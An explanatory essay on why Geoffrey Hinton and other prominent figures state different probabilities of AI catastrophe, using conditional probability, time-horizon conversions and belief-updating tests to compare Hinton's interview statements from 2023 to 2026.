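# Why prominent figures give different odds of AI catastrophe in different interviews

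## What people mean when they give odds of AI catastrophe

In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience that he put the existential threat from AI at more than 50%. In the same answer, he gave a figure of 10 to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

Many other prominent people have put a number on the same fear, and quite a few have given different numbers in different years or to different listeners. People informally call such a number p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The probability someone states may differ from what they believe. Speakers also mean different things by "catastrophe", such as the death of every human being or machines ending up in charge, and they often don't say which they mean.

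### A number for a belief

These figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen. *What is "p(doom)"?*, a guide from the educational site AISafety.info, compares them with a spectator's hunch about a match between two teams that have never met. Someone who gives team A a 20% chance expects it to lose four times for every win, and so might bet against it at 4 to 1. The spectator has no past results to count and no formal model that yields exactly 20.

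The more familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer who knows how many drivers in a thousand crashed last year can estimate how many will crash next year. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, since humanity has never gone extinct and nobody has yet built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A forecaster can get a rate by including other kinds of events, such as the extinctions of other species or past causes of mass death. AISafety.info advises caution about such rates, and I think that is right because the rate depends on which events the forecaster includes. Humanity's survival so far doesn't help much either, because nobody would be around to record an extinction.

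Odds of extinction also differ from sports odds because nobody can check them against a record of results. After a few hundred matches, a spectator can see whether the teams given a 20% chance won about a fifth of the time. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious ones.

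It would be hard to defend "10%" against that complaint as a measurement, but it is easier to defend as a report of what somebody believes. It is also clearer than words, since "I'm optimistic" can mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. AISafety.info gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist when asked for her p(doom). When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%.

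### From a forum comment to general news

The programmer Tim Tyler was presumably the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where many early arguments over AI risk took place. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. He was talking about the end of the world from any cause. People later narrowed the term to mean the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

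For years the expression was shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. That July, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) introduced Australians to a question AI experts had been asking one another, "What's your p(doom)?" By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as a question circulating in tech.

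Some people who took the danger seriously disliked the term "p(doom)". In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King argued that it had become a shibboleth, with people giving a high number partly to show which group they belonged to and opponents using the habit to mock them. He also thought it was poor persuasion, since most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim about AI odd. He wrote that it was better to tell a general audience in ordinary language that AI is risky.

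In September 2026, an Anthropic employee's estimate reached a general audience. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

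Two days later, Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views for Coxon's post. Hubinger's figure went straight into headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton told the BBC 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or fear-based marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public.

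Neither reading fits the history, because people in the field had been giving odds of this size for years. The audience had changed. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risks they accept from aeroplanes and medicines, and by that standard it is appallingly high. It is as if Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

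### What a complete statement has to fix

A driver's odds of having a car accident depend on whether a scraped bumper counts or only a crash that puts someone in hospital. They also depend on the period. If her chance of a collision is 5% in any one year, her chance of at least one in fifty years is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, even though her driving is no worse. The odds change again with what she takes for granted. Her odds if she drives home on ice tonight differ from her overall odds for tonight, because she may well take the train. Finally, her answer depends on whose judgement she reports. Going by her own clean record, she might say 3% a year, then raise it to 5% on learning that her insurer and her husband both think less of her driving than she does.

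A statement of the odds of AI catastrophe needs to specify the event, the period within which it must happen, the conditions it assumes, and whose view it is.

The most obvious confusion is over which event the odds refer to. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he meant "the last human drawing the last breath". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Speakers also differ over which causes they count. Some include only AI systems that act against human wishes, while others also include people who might use AI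 to make a biological weapon.

A reader's comment under King's post illustrates how badly two people can mislead each other this way. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning the chance of a takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control from humans, whether or not people die. Bob says his is 5%, meaning the chance of extinction. He also thinks a takeover is 95% likely but considers it a sacrifice worth making. They nearly agree about what will happen, but Alice concludes that Bob sees almost no danger.

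The reverse also occurs, where one percentage covers two very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* set Hinton's 10% beside another 10% from more than 270 experts whom the MIT AI Risk Initiative had consulted. Their catastrophe was over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in financial losses, within five years and without further safeguards. A million deaths is about one for every 8,000 people alive. (The figure itself may be rough: a chart in Scribner's article, apparently from the same research, has 12.8% to 21.5% for separate kinds of risk.)

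King found people using p(doom) to mean the chance of death by AI within five to ten years, but also within 80 to 200 years. He noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently meant at any time. If the event and conditions stay the same, a longer time horizon cannot lower the probability, so someone can consistently give odds of 5% for this decade and 30% for this century.

Reporters can misreport a forecast's time frame even when the speaker gives one. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" is 2030 at the latest. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attached the 10% to "this decade", although the article itself had the wording right. This error shortened the forecast by almost six years and made it much more alarming.

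Conditions call for a little arithmetic. A conditional probability is the probability of one event if another happens first. Take AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches people across most mental work, and suppose that a catastrophe could only come after somebody builds it. Then

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI),

where the upright bar means "given". Now take two researchers who agree that AGI would bring catastrophe half the time. One thinks AGI 80% likely by 2040 and the other thinks it 10% likely. Their figures for catastrophe by 2040 will be 40% and 5%, and the entire gap comes from a disagreement about the pace of technology. A reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed for this reason that people give the two factors separately.

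Other conditions concern what people will do. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if we build it without more robust alignment. Without that condition, his claim would be an unconditional prediction. AISafety.info reports a related complaint from the physicist Michael Nielsen, that people in the industry treat the probability of doom as fixed, whatever they themselves choose to do. A forecaster who gives one overall number has already made a guess about regulation and how careful the companies will be, and the listener usually can't tell what that guess was.

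People pay the least attention to whose views the odds reflect. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after giving weight to other people's opinions, including those they disagree with. Hinton's two numbers from June 2024 closely fit this distinction. He put the odds at more than 50% on his own reasoning, and at 10 to 20% after allowing for everyone else's views. A person can sincerely give both numbers. Someone deciding how to act would normally want the all-things-considered view, but someone pooling the judgement of ten experts should ask for independent impressions. If the experts have already moved towards one another's views, they will look more united than their separate reasoning would make them, and pooling their answers will count some opinions twice.

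Hubinger's statement meets these standards fairly well. He specified the event (all humans die) and the horizon (ten years). Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that he spoke for himself and not for Anthropic, and that he later described the risk from present models as low. But he named no condition, and "I personally think" leaves unclear whether he had already adjusted for the views of colleagues who worry less. "Greater than 10%" also gives only a lower bound, so someone who believed 11% and someone who believed 60% could both truthfully write it.

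### Why the same person's answers might vary

If a well-known researcher says 10% in one interview and 30% in another, there are four possible explanations. She may have updated her probability because of new evidence or a new argument. The definition may have shifted, so that she was answering questions about different events, time horizons or conditions, or giving her independent impression in one interview and her all-things-considered view in the other. There may be an audience effect, where the number she states depends on who is listening or what she wants them to do. Coxon alleged something similar when he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private. Or she may have improvised a number without having a settled estimate, in which case it could vary with whatever she was thinking about that day, as AISafety.info says such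 numbers do.

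## When two stated odds conflict, and how to tell why

Two numbers from the same person conflict only if no single set of beliefs could have produced both. Probability theory has strict rules for checking this when the person gave both numbers at the same time, and a looser rule when they gave them months or years apart. Readers can apply these rules without knowing the true odds of catastrophe.

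### Numbers from the same moment

An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. An AI takeover in which everybody dies is one kind of AI takeover, so a speaker who puts the odds of takeover at 10% can't consistently put the odds of a takeover that kills everybody at 20%.

Two bets show the mistake. By her own figures, this speaker should be willing to pay 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI takes over and everybody dies. She should also be willing to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket worth $1 if AI takes over at all. After both trades she is down 10 cents. If AI takes over and everybody dies, she collects $1 and owes $1, so she is still down 10 cents. If AI takes over and anyone survives, she owes $1 and collects nothing, so she loses $1.10. If AI doesn't take over, both tickets are worthless and she loses 10 cents. Her figures would be just as faulty if she never bet,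 because a takeover that kills everybody can't be more likely than a takeover of any kind.

The rule applies less often than it seems to, because many of the events people talk about only overlap. For example, someone might use AI to design a virus that kills everybody, without any AI system taking control. So 15% for extinction by any route involving AI and 10% for AI takeover can be consistent, if the chance of extinction without a takeover is at least 5%.

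Even when the rule applies, knowing that two odds satisfy it may not be very informative. In 2025 TechSpot quoted Hinton as giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", which he called "just a wild guess". In December 2024 he had given the same range for human extinction. Suppose both figures cover the same period and extinction could come only through a takeover. His ranges would then allow 15% for each, which would mean a takeover is certain to kill everyone, or 20% for takeover and 10% for extinction, which would mean a takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

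The rule about longer horizons is a special case of this one, because extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2054.

Conditional figures have to fit with the overall one too. Suppose a speaker thinks it 50% likely that somebody builds superintelligence, and 40% likely that catastrophe follows if they do. Her overall odds are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%, as long as she sees no risk otherwise. If she also sees a 5% risk from weaker systems in a world without superintelligence, she has to add 0.5 × 0.05, which brings the total to 22.5%. In general,

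P(doom) = P(S) × P(doom | S) + P(not S) × P(doom | not S),

where S stands for somebody building superintelligence. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between them. A speaker who says 40% in one interview and 20% in the next may have expressed a single unchanged opinion.

The formula also works backwards. If she puts the odds of catastrophe at 20% overall and 40% if somebody builds superintelligence, and sees no other source of risk, she implies a 50% chance that somebody will build it. If she tells another interviewer the same week that superintelligence is almost certain to be built, her three claims conflict, even though any two of them are consistent.

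All of these checks apply to one viewpoint at a time, so Hinton's pair of figures from June 2024 breaks no rule.

### Thirty years against ten

In December 2024, Hinton gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI could lead to human extinction in the next three decades, Julia Conley reported for the news site Common Dreams. In September 2026, he told the BBC that 10% within a single decade seemed not unreasonable. The second estimate covers a much shorter period, so comparing only the percentages could mislead readers into thinking that his fear had eased or stayed the same.

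The simplest way to compare a thirty-year estimate with a ten-year one is to assume the same risk every year. Getting through thirty years then means getting through three decades, each with the same odds. If the thirty-year risk is 10%, the chance of surviving all three decades is 90%, and the chance of surviving any one of them is the cube root of 0.9, about 96.5%, which leaves a risk of about 3.5% per decade. A thirty-year risk of 20% converts to about 7% per decade. In the other direction, a 10% risk per decade leaves a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 chance of getting through all thirty years, so the thirty-year risk is about 27%.

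| Hinton's statement | Risk per year | Risk per decade | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, low end: 10% within 30 years | 0.35% | 3.5% | 10% |
| December 2024, high end: 20% within 30 years | 0.74% | 7.2% | 20% |
| September 2026: 10% within a decade | 1.05% | 10% | 27% |

So while the headline number fell or stood still, the implied rate rose by about 40% at the least, and perhaps almost threefold.

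A constant yearly risk suits AI less well than it suits car accidents, since one year's driving is much like the next. Suppose nearly all the danger from AI comes when somebody first builds superintelligence, and that Hinton would put the chance of extinction at that point at 12%. In December 2024 he might have thought superintelligence 40% likely within ten years and 95% likely within thirty. His odds of extinction would then have been 4.8% over ten years and 11.4% over thirty. By September 2026 he might have thought it 85% likely within ten years and 98% likely within thirty, which gives 10.2% and 11.8%. I invented these inputs, but they reproduce both of his public statements. The thirty-year figure hardly changes because he would only have come to expect superintelligence sooner.

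Hinton's other remarks give this account some support. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), quotes him as saying in the same BBC interview that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now thinks perhaps 10 or fewer. Two months later he expected AI to become more intelligent than people within three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

In October 2026 he again gave 10 to 20% for extinction, this time over the coming decades, in an interview that 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) describes. If the risk were a steady 10% per decade, the total would pass 20% early in the third decade, so a range that stops at 20% fits better with a danger that mostly comes at once. This evidence is weak, because "decades" could mean just two, and the total would then be 19%.

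Hinton's statements of 2024 and 2026 therefore don't contradict each other. He seems to have changed his mind about the date, but perhaps not about how deadly superintelligence would be. The 27% is useful for comparing the two statements, but it isn't his own estimate, and it depends on an assumption he may well reject.

### Numbers from different years

A rational forecaster may change her number whenever she learns something, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If she says 10% today and is sure she will say 20% next year, she already believes the evidence will justify 20%, so she should say 20% now. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on how language models revise their beliefs, states the rule formally. The probability she holds now must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Mathematicians call a sequence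 with this property a martingale.

The rule applies only to the average of a forecaster's possible future estimates, so her estimate can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. A forecaster at 10% might see a one-in-five chance that next year's research will raise her estimate to 30%, and a four-in-five chance that it will lower it to 5%. The average is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, which satisfies the rule even though her estimate will probably fall.

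*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. If each of the last three days carries an even chance of a gaffe, his odds of winning start at one in eight. They double after each day without a gaffe and drop to zero if he makes one. The odds of an AI catastrophe by a fixed year could move the opposite way, falling a little with each uneventful year and very occasionally jumping, so a run of small changes in one direction doesn't prove bias.

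Augenblick and Rabin turned the martingale rule into a test that needs only the stated numbers. Their idea is that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster who starts at p0 and ends at pT,

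expected movement = expected value of [p0(1 − p0) − pT(1 − pT)].

The right-hand side is the expected reduction in her uncertainty. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways the evidence could have turned out.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the equality. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%. If the first toss comes up tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it comes up heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each branch has an even chance, so the average movement is 3/16. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and ends at zero.

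The proof takes two lines of algebra. For a single change from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster knows 2p − 1 before the news arrives, and p − q averages zero by the martingale rule, so their product also averages zero. The sum over many changes therefore averages zero too.

An invented speaker gives 10%, then 50%, then 15% for the same catastrophe by the same date. Her movement is 0.4² + 0.35² = 0.16 + 0.1225 = 0.2825. Her uncertainty was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at the start and is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 at the end, so the reduction is −0.0375. After two large changes of mind, she is slightly less certain than when she began. Her movement exceeds her uncertainty reduction by 0.32.

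She may have been perfectly rational and seen unusual evidence, even though this looks bad. Someone at 10% can reach 50% with a probability of at most one in five, because the average of her possible later estimates must equal 10%. From 50%, she can drop to 15% with a probability of at most about 59%, and only if she would otherwise become certain of doom. The product is almost 12%, so a rational person could follow this exact path at most about one time in eight.

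Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit for a single path. If a rational forecaster starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer, her total movement will exceed 1.64 at most 5% of the time. The invented speaker would need eleven forty-point swings to exceed that. Augenblick and Rabin also show that there is no corresponding lower limit, so someone who has repeated 10% for years may have seen nothing decisive.

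Averaging over many people works better because their luck cancels out. In a large group of rational forecasters who all start at 10% and each study a separate danger, bad news might raise a fifth of them to 50% and good news might lower the rest to zero. Those who drop to zero have a movement of 0.01 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.09, an excess of −0.08. Those who rise to 50% have an excess of 0.32, and nothing they learn later changes it on this measure, because 2p − 1 is zero at 50%. The group's average excess is four fifths of −0.08 plus one fifth of 0.32, which is zero. If a large group of real speakers had an average excess of 0.32, luck would be a poor explanation.

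Augenblick and Rabin ran such a comparison on more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters revised their forecasts about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and those who made large revisions on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, price movement came close to matching the gain in certainty once the economists removed the rapid jitter of trading.

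*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets. Much of the news about AI risk is arguably weak evidence, such as another resignation or a slightly better model. If prominent speakers share this tendency, their stated odds will change more than they should in response to such news, even when they sincerely report what they believe.

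The test would be hard to run on public statements about AI. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using it on any dataset with a total movement below 3, and reaching 3 would take eleven people as changeable as the invented speaker. Prominent figures also react to the same events, so eleven who were alarmed by the release of GPT-4 would count for much less than eleven independent cases. And every number in a path has to concern the same event by the same date. Hinton's 2024 forecast runs to 2054 and his 2026 forecast runs to 2036, so the squared difference between them doesn't measure a change in his belief about the same outcome.

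### What each explanation predicts

If a speaker has updated, her odds should change at a particular time. Someone who moved from 10% to 30% because of something she learned in March should say roughly 10% before March and 30% afterwards, whoever is asking, and should be able to name what she learned. Hinton's exchange on BBC radio in December 2024 fits this poorly. According to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024), when he was asked whether anything had changed since his earlier estimate of 10%, he answered "not really" and gave 10 to 20%, and a politician on the programme remarked that the figure had gone up. His shorter time scale looks more like an update, since he repeated it in November to an American audience, though he gave the BBC no reason for it.

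If two odds differ because the definition of catastrophe shifted, they should agree once the questions match. A speaker who has said 40% for takeover by 2100 and 5% for extinction by 2035 should give a single number when two interviewers ask about the same event with the same deadline. A speaker with settled beliefs should also usually give different numbers to different questions. Hinton has used 10 to 20% both for extinction within three decades and for takeover with no stated deadline. In September 2026 he also used it for "catastrophic harm", as NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reported. Three separate estimates would be unlikely to share the same bounds, so he probably has one rough sense of the danger and gives the same range for whichever bad outcome is being discussed.

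An audience effect should produce different answers to the same question within a few weeks, too short a time for new evidence to easily explain the difference. The answers should also differ in a direction that suits the speaker, perhaps lower to investors and higher to legislators she wants to act. Coxon claims there is such an effect among executives, and checking this would require a record of what they say in private.

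Improvised numbers are likely to be round and to vary regardless of date or audience. They are also likely to come with disclaimers, such as Hinton's "wild guess" about takeover or the "gut feeling" behind his figure for catastrophic harm. And they are likely to move towards any number the interviewer has just mentioned, which psychologists call anchoring. Before Hinton said 10% on the BBC, the presenter asked him about a "greater than 10% chance", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

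These predictions overlap, because careful people also use round numbers and disclaimers, since a figure like "11.3%" would imply a precision nobody has. In the BBC interview Hinton said nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but NDTV also quoted him as calling it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He apparently had a firm view that the risk was well above 1%, but not of how far above.

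Updating can look like an audience effect when a speaker changes jobs. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, the same spring that GPT-4 gave many researchers new grounds for worry. A rise in his stated odds at that point could reflect new evidence or his greater freedom to speak. Audiences and definitions also tend to change together, because a senator and a podcast host will rarely word the question the same way. In the Augenblick–Rabin test, audience effects, shifting definitions and guessing could all show up as excess movement. Matching the questions would remove the part due to shifting definitions, but the test wouldn't separate audience effects from guessing.

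In October 2026, Hinton said that his numbers weren't predictions and that he only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. Nobody would get into a car, he said, if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. His account fits both an audience effect, since he chose the number for its effect on the listener, and an improvisation, since there may be no settled estimate behind it.

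Two answers to the same question in the same month would help to separate the explanations, and Hinton's figures from September 2026 come close to that. But the BBC asked him about the death of all humans within a decade, while his figure for NDTV concerned catastrophic harm with no stated deadline. He gave a slightly higher range for the broader event, as we would expect if his beliefs were consistent, but he might also have given those ranges if he was guessing each time.

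## The Turing Award winners: Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. They disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Hinton has given odds of a catastrophe about ten times since 2023. Bengio's best-known estimate dates from July 2023, and he explained part of how he reached it. LeCun prefers to name other disasters he considers more likely than an AI catastrophe.

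### Hinton's answers since 2023

The table lists Hinton's main public statements. A dash marks a detail missing from the published accounts.

| Date and venue | Question | Event | Horizon | Number | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | What are the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity"? | Extinction | None | Between 0 and 100% | "not inconceivable" |
| 2023 | — | Catastrophic outcome | — | About 10% | — |
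| June 2024, METR question session | — | "Existential threat" | — | Above 50% on his own view, 10–20% after weighing others' | "sort of" |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | Has he changed his mind about one-in-ten odds of an AI apocalypse? | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | — |
| April 2025, CBS | — | Takeover | — | 10–20% | "wild guess" |
| 9 July 2025, session with Nicholas Thompson | Is the risk about 20% in the next 20 years? | "Something catastrophic", then everyone's death | 20 years | About 20% | "gut feelings" |
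| August 2026, CNN | — | — | — | 10–20% | "wild guess" |
| 9 September 2026, BBC Newsnight | Is there a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans? | Extinction | 10 years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | "nobody knows how to estimate it" |
| September 2026, NDTV | — | Catastrophic harm | — | 10–20% | "gut feeling" |
| October 2026, the Guardian | — | Extinction | Coming decades | 10–20%, possibly an earlier figure | Not a prediction |
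| October 2026, press talk in Vienna | — | Extinction | — | 10–20% | A signal that the danger is serious |
| November 2026, Die Presse | — | Humanity's survival | — | 80–90% | — |

Hinton's odds are 10 to 20% in eight of these twelve entries, including one stated as an 80 to 90% chance of survival. He has a reputation for raising his odds, but the event and the deadline have changed far more than the number.

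### From no number to 10%

In March 2023 the CBS reporter Brook Silva-Braga asked Hinton for the chances of AI wiping out humanity, and told him he could laugh the question off. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, Hinton laughed, put the chances between "naught percent and 100 percent", called the outcome "not inconceivable" and added, "That's all I'll say." The post concludes that Hinton might or might not put the risk above 1%, and might simply not have wanted a number on the record.

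Hinton may have held back because he still worked at Google. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review visited him four days before Hinton announced his departure. According to Heaven in *Erschreckend, wenn man das sieht*, Hinton wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and felt he couldn't while Google paid him. If so, this was an audience effect, in which he limited what he said because of his employer.

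But in the same CBS interview, Hinton said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. He now thought it might take 20 or fewer, and he wouldn't rule out five. If Google's interests had been holding him back, he would presumably have kept these forecasts to himself too. It is at least as likely that he had no estimate of the odds of extinction.

Journalists described his fears in words instead. Heaven wrote of a small but, for Hinton, very real danger that AI would be a catastrophe. Der Freitag's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a German version of a Guardian article from the same month, reported his fear that progress in AI could end civilisation within 20 years. A reader of only the second article would have thought him much more alarmed than a reader of only the first.

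凤凰网 dates Hinton's first 10% estimate to later in 2023, the year he left Google, and describes the event as AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity. By then he had changed his mind about the technology. Heaven reported that GPT-4 convinced him machines would become much smarter than he had expected, and Fortune reported in May 2023 that he had recently revised his view of how well such systems could reason. These reports are good evidence that he changed his view of what AI can do, but there is no evidence that his odds of catastrophe rose to 10%, because he had given no earlier odds.

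### Whether he raised his odds in 2024

Many newspapers wrote in December 2024 that Hinton had raised his estimate of the risk. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), a Hungarian article based on the Guardian's, reported that he had shortened the odds on AI wiping out humanity. ZME Science also wrote that his estimate seemed to have risen, and attributed this to faster progress than he had expected and too little regulation.

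Hinton's own answer on Radio 4's *Today* programme was less clear. He said "not really", then gave odds of 10 to 20%. Sajid Javid, the former chancellor of the exchequer, told him his estimate was going up. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), Hinton replied that if there was any change, it was upwards.

He had already given 10 to 20% six months earlier, at a question session held by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Any change from 10% had therefore happened by June, and the December headlines reported it late. The new range also includes the old figure, so he could have given both answers without changing his mind.

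The two estimates may also refer to different events. In Magyar Nemzet's account, the earlier 10% was for a catastrophic outcome and the new range was for extinction. Taken literally, that makes the increase larger than it looks. If Hinton had thought in 2023 that half of all AI catastrophes would kill everyone, his odds of extinction would have been 5%, and by December 2024 they would have at least doubled and perhaps quadrupled. He would be unlikely to answer "not really" when asked whether anything had changed after such a large increase. More likely, either Hinton or the reporters were using "catastrophe" and "extinction" interchangeably.

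The deadline is no more certain. ZME Science applies the 30-year horizon to the earlier 10% as well as the new range, while Magyar Nemzet applies it only to the new range. In 凤凰网's version of the exchange, the presenter asks about an AI apocalypse, and neither man mentions extinction or thirty years. Both details may come from an unquoted part of the programme or from a reporter's summary, so any ten-year risk calculated from this answer is only as reliable as the reporting.

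Shifting definitions therefore explain the apparent rise in Hinton's odds in 2024 better than a change in his views does. If he did change his mind, it was between 2023 and June 2024, and by too little for him to think it worth mentioning.

### More than 50%, or 10 to 20%

The first of Hinton's two figures from June 2024 was his independent impression, and the second was his all-things-considered view. They seem to contradict each other more plainly than anything else in his record, but they are consistent if a sensible way of combining his impression with other people's opinions produces the second number.

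The simplest way is a weighted average. If w is the weight he gives his own reasoning, and m is the average of other people's odds, then

combined odds = w × own odds + (1 − w) × m.

Suppose his own odds were exactly 50% and everybody else's were zero. To reach 20%, the top of his range, he would need a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. If his own odds were higher, or anybody else saw some danger, the weight would have to be lower still. With others averaging 5%, a combined figure of 15% gives

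w = (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 22%.

So he was giving his own opinion roughly the weight of one among five. That is modest for someone who helped found the field, but not irrational.

He could also have given his own view as much weight as everybody else's combined. Forecasters sometimes average odds instead of percentages, by multiplying the odds and taking a root. If Hinton's own estimate was 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and his acquaintances' was 3% (about 1 to 32), the average is the square root of 1/32, or about 1 to 5.7. That is a probability of 15%, in the middle of his range. The June figures don't contradict each other on either method.

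They do make Hinton's later figures harder to interpret. If the 10 to 20% he gives in public is the combined figure, it depends mostly on what other people think. If his own odds had a weight of one fifth, a rise in them from 50% to 70% would move a combined figure of 15% only to 19%. His own estimate could therefore have risen sharply since 2024 while his public figure stayed between 10 and 20%.

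He told METR that he didn't usually give the higher figure "because there are other people who think it's less". That sounds like deference to colleagues, but as with an audience effect, most listeners hear only the lower number. In the accounts of his 2025 and 2026 interviews, he doesn't say whether he is giving his own view or the combined one.

### One range for several events

In another CBS interview in April 2025, Hinton said the chance that AI would become much smarter than people and take control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that nearly all the experts could agree on that. He then said he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10 to 20%, which he called a wild guess (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

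This time Hinton gave odds of an AI takeover and didn't mention how many people would die. The headline of CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* also emphasizes takeover. He would probably defend the wide interval, from 1 to 99%, more strongly than the rest of his answer. He presented it as something experts agree on, but introduced the narrower range by citing another man's opinion.

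Three months later, the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Hinton, who appeared at a conference by video link. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), which includes a transcript, dates the session to 9 July 2025. Thompson asked whether he had understood correctly from Hinton's public comments that Hinton saw about a 20% risk of "something catastrophic" befalling humanity within 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton replied, adding that such numbers were all gut feelings and that there was no really good way to estimate them.

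None of the earlier statements in the table matches Thompson's summary. In December 2024 Hinton had given a range with an upper end of 20%, over a period that the press reported as 30 years. Thompson kept the upper end, dropped the lower end and shortened the period by ten years. If the risk were the same every year, 20% in 20 years would amount to about 28% in 30, so someone comparing the two interviews would think Hinton had grown more worried, when he had only agreed to a journalist's paraphrase.

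The event Hinton was estimating then changed within the same conversation. He had compared AI to a cute tiger cub that might be dangerous when it grew up, and Thompson asked whether the odds of the tiger eating its owner were 20% in the next 20 years. Hinton called it a good bet. Thompson then asked how the cub would devour everyone in the room, "or 20% of us", and was corrected, presumably by Hinton (the transcript runs the two speakers together), to a 20% chance of it devouring all of us. Within about a minute, 20% had gone from the odds of something catastrophic to the odds of everybody's death, and he could have meant both exactly only if he believed that any catastrophe would kill everyone.

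Hinton almost certainly didn't mean both numbers exactly. In the same interview, he admitted that his 2016 prediction that AI would replace most radiologists within five years had been wrong by about a factor of three, then quickly added that he didn't mean exactly three. He seems to treat all such numbers as rough estimates.

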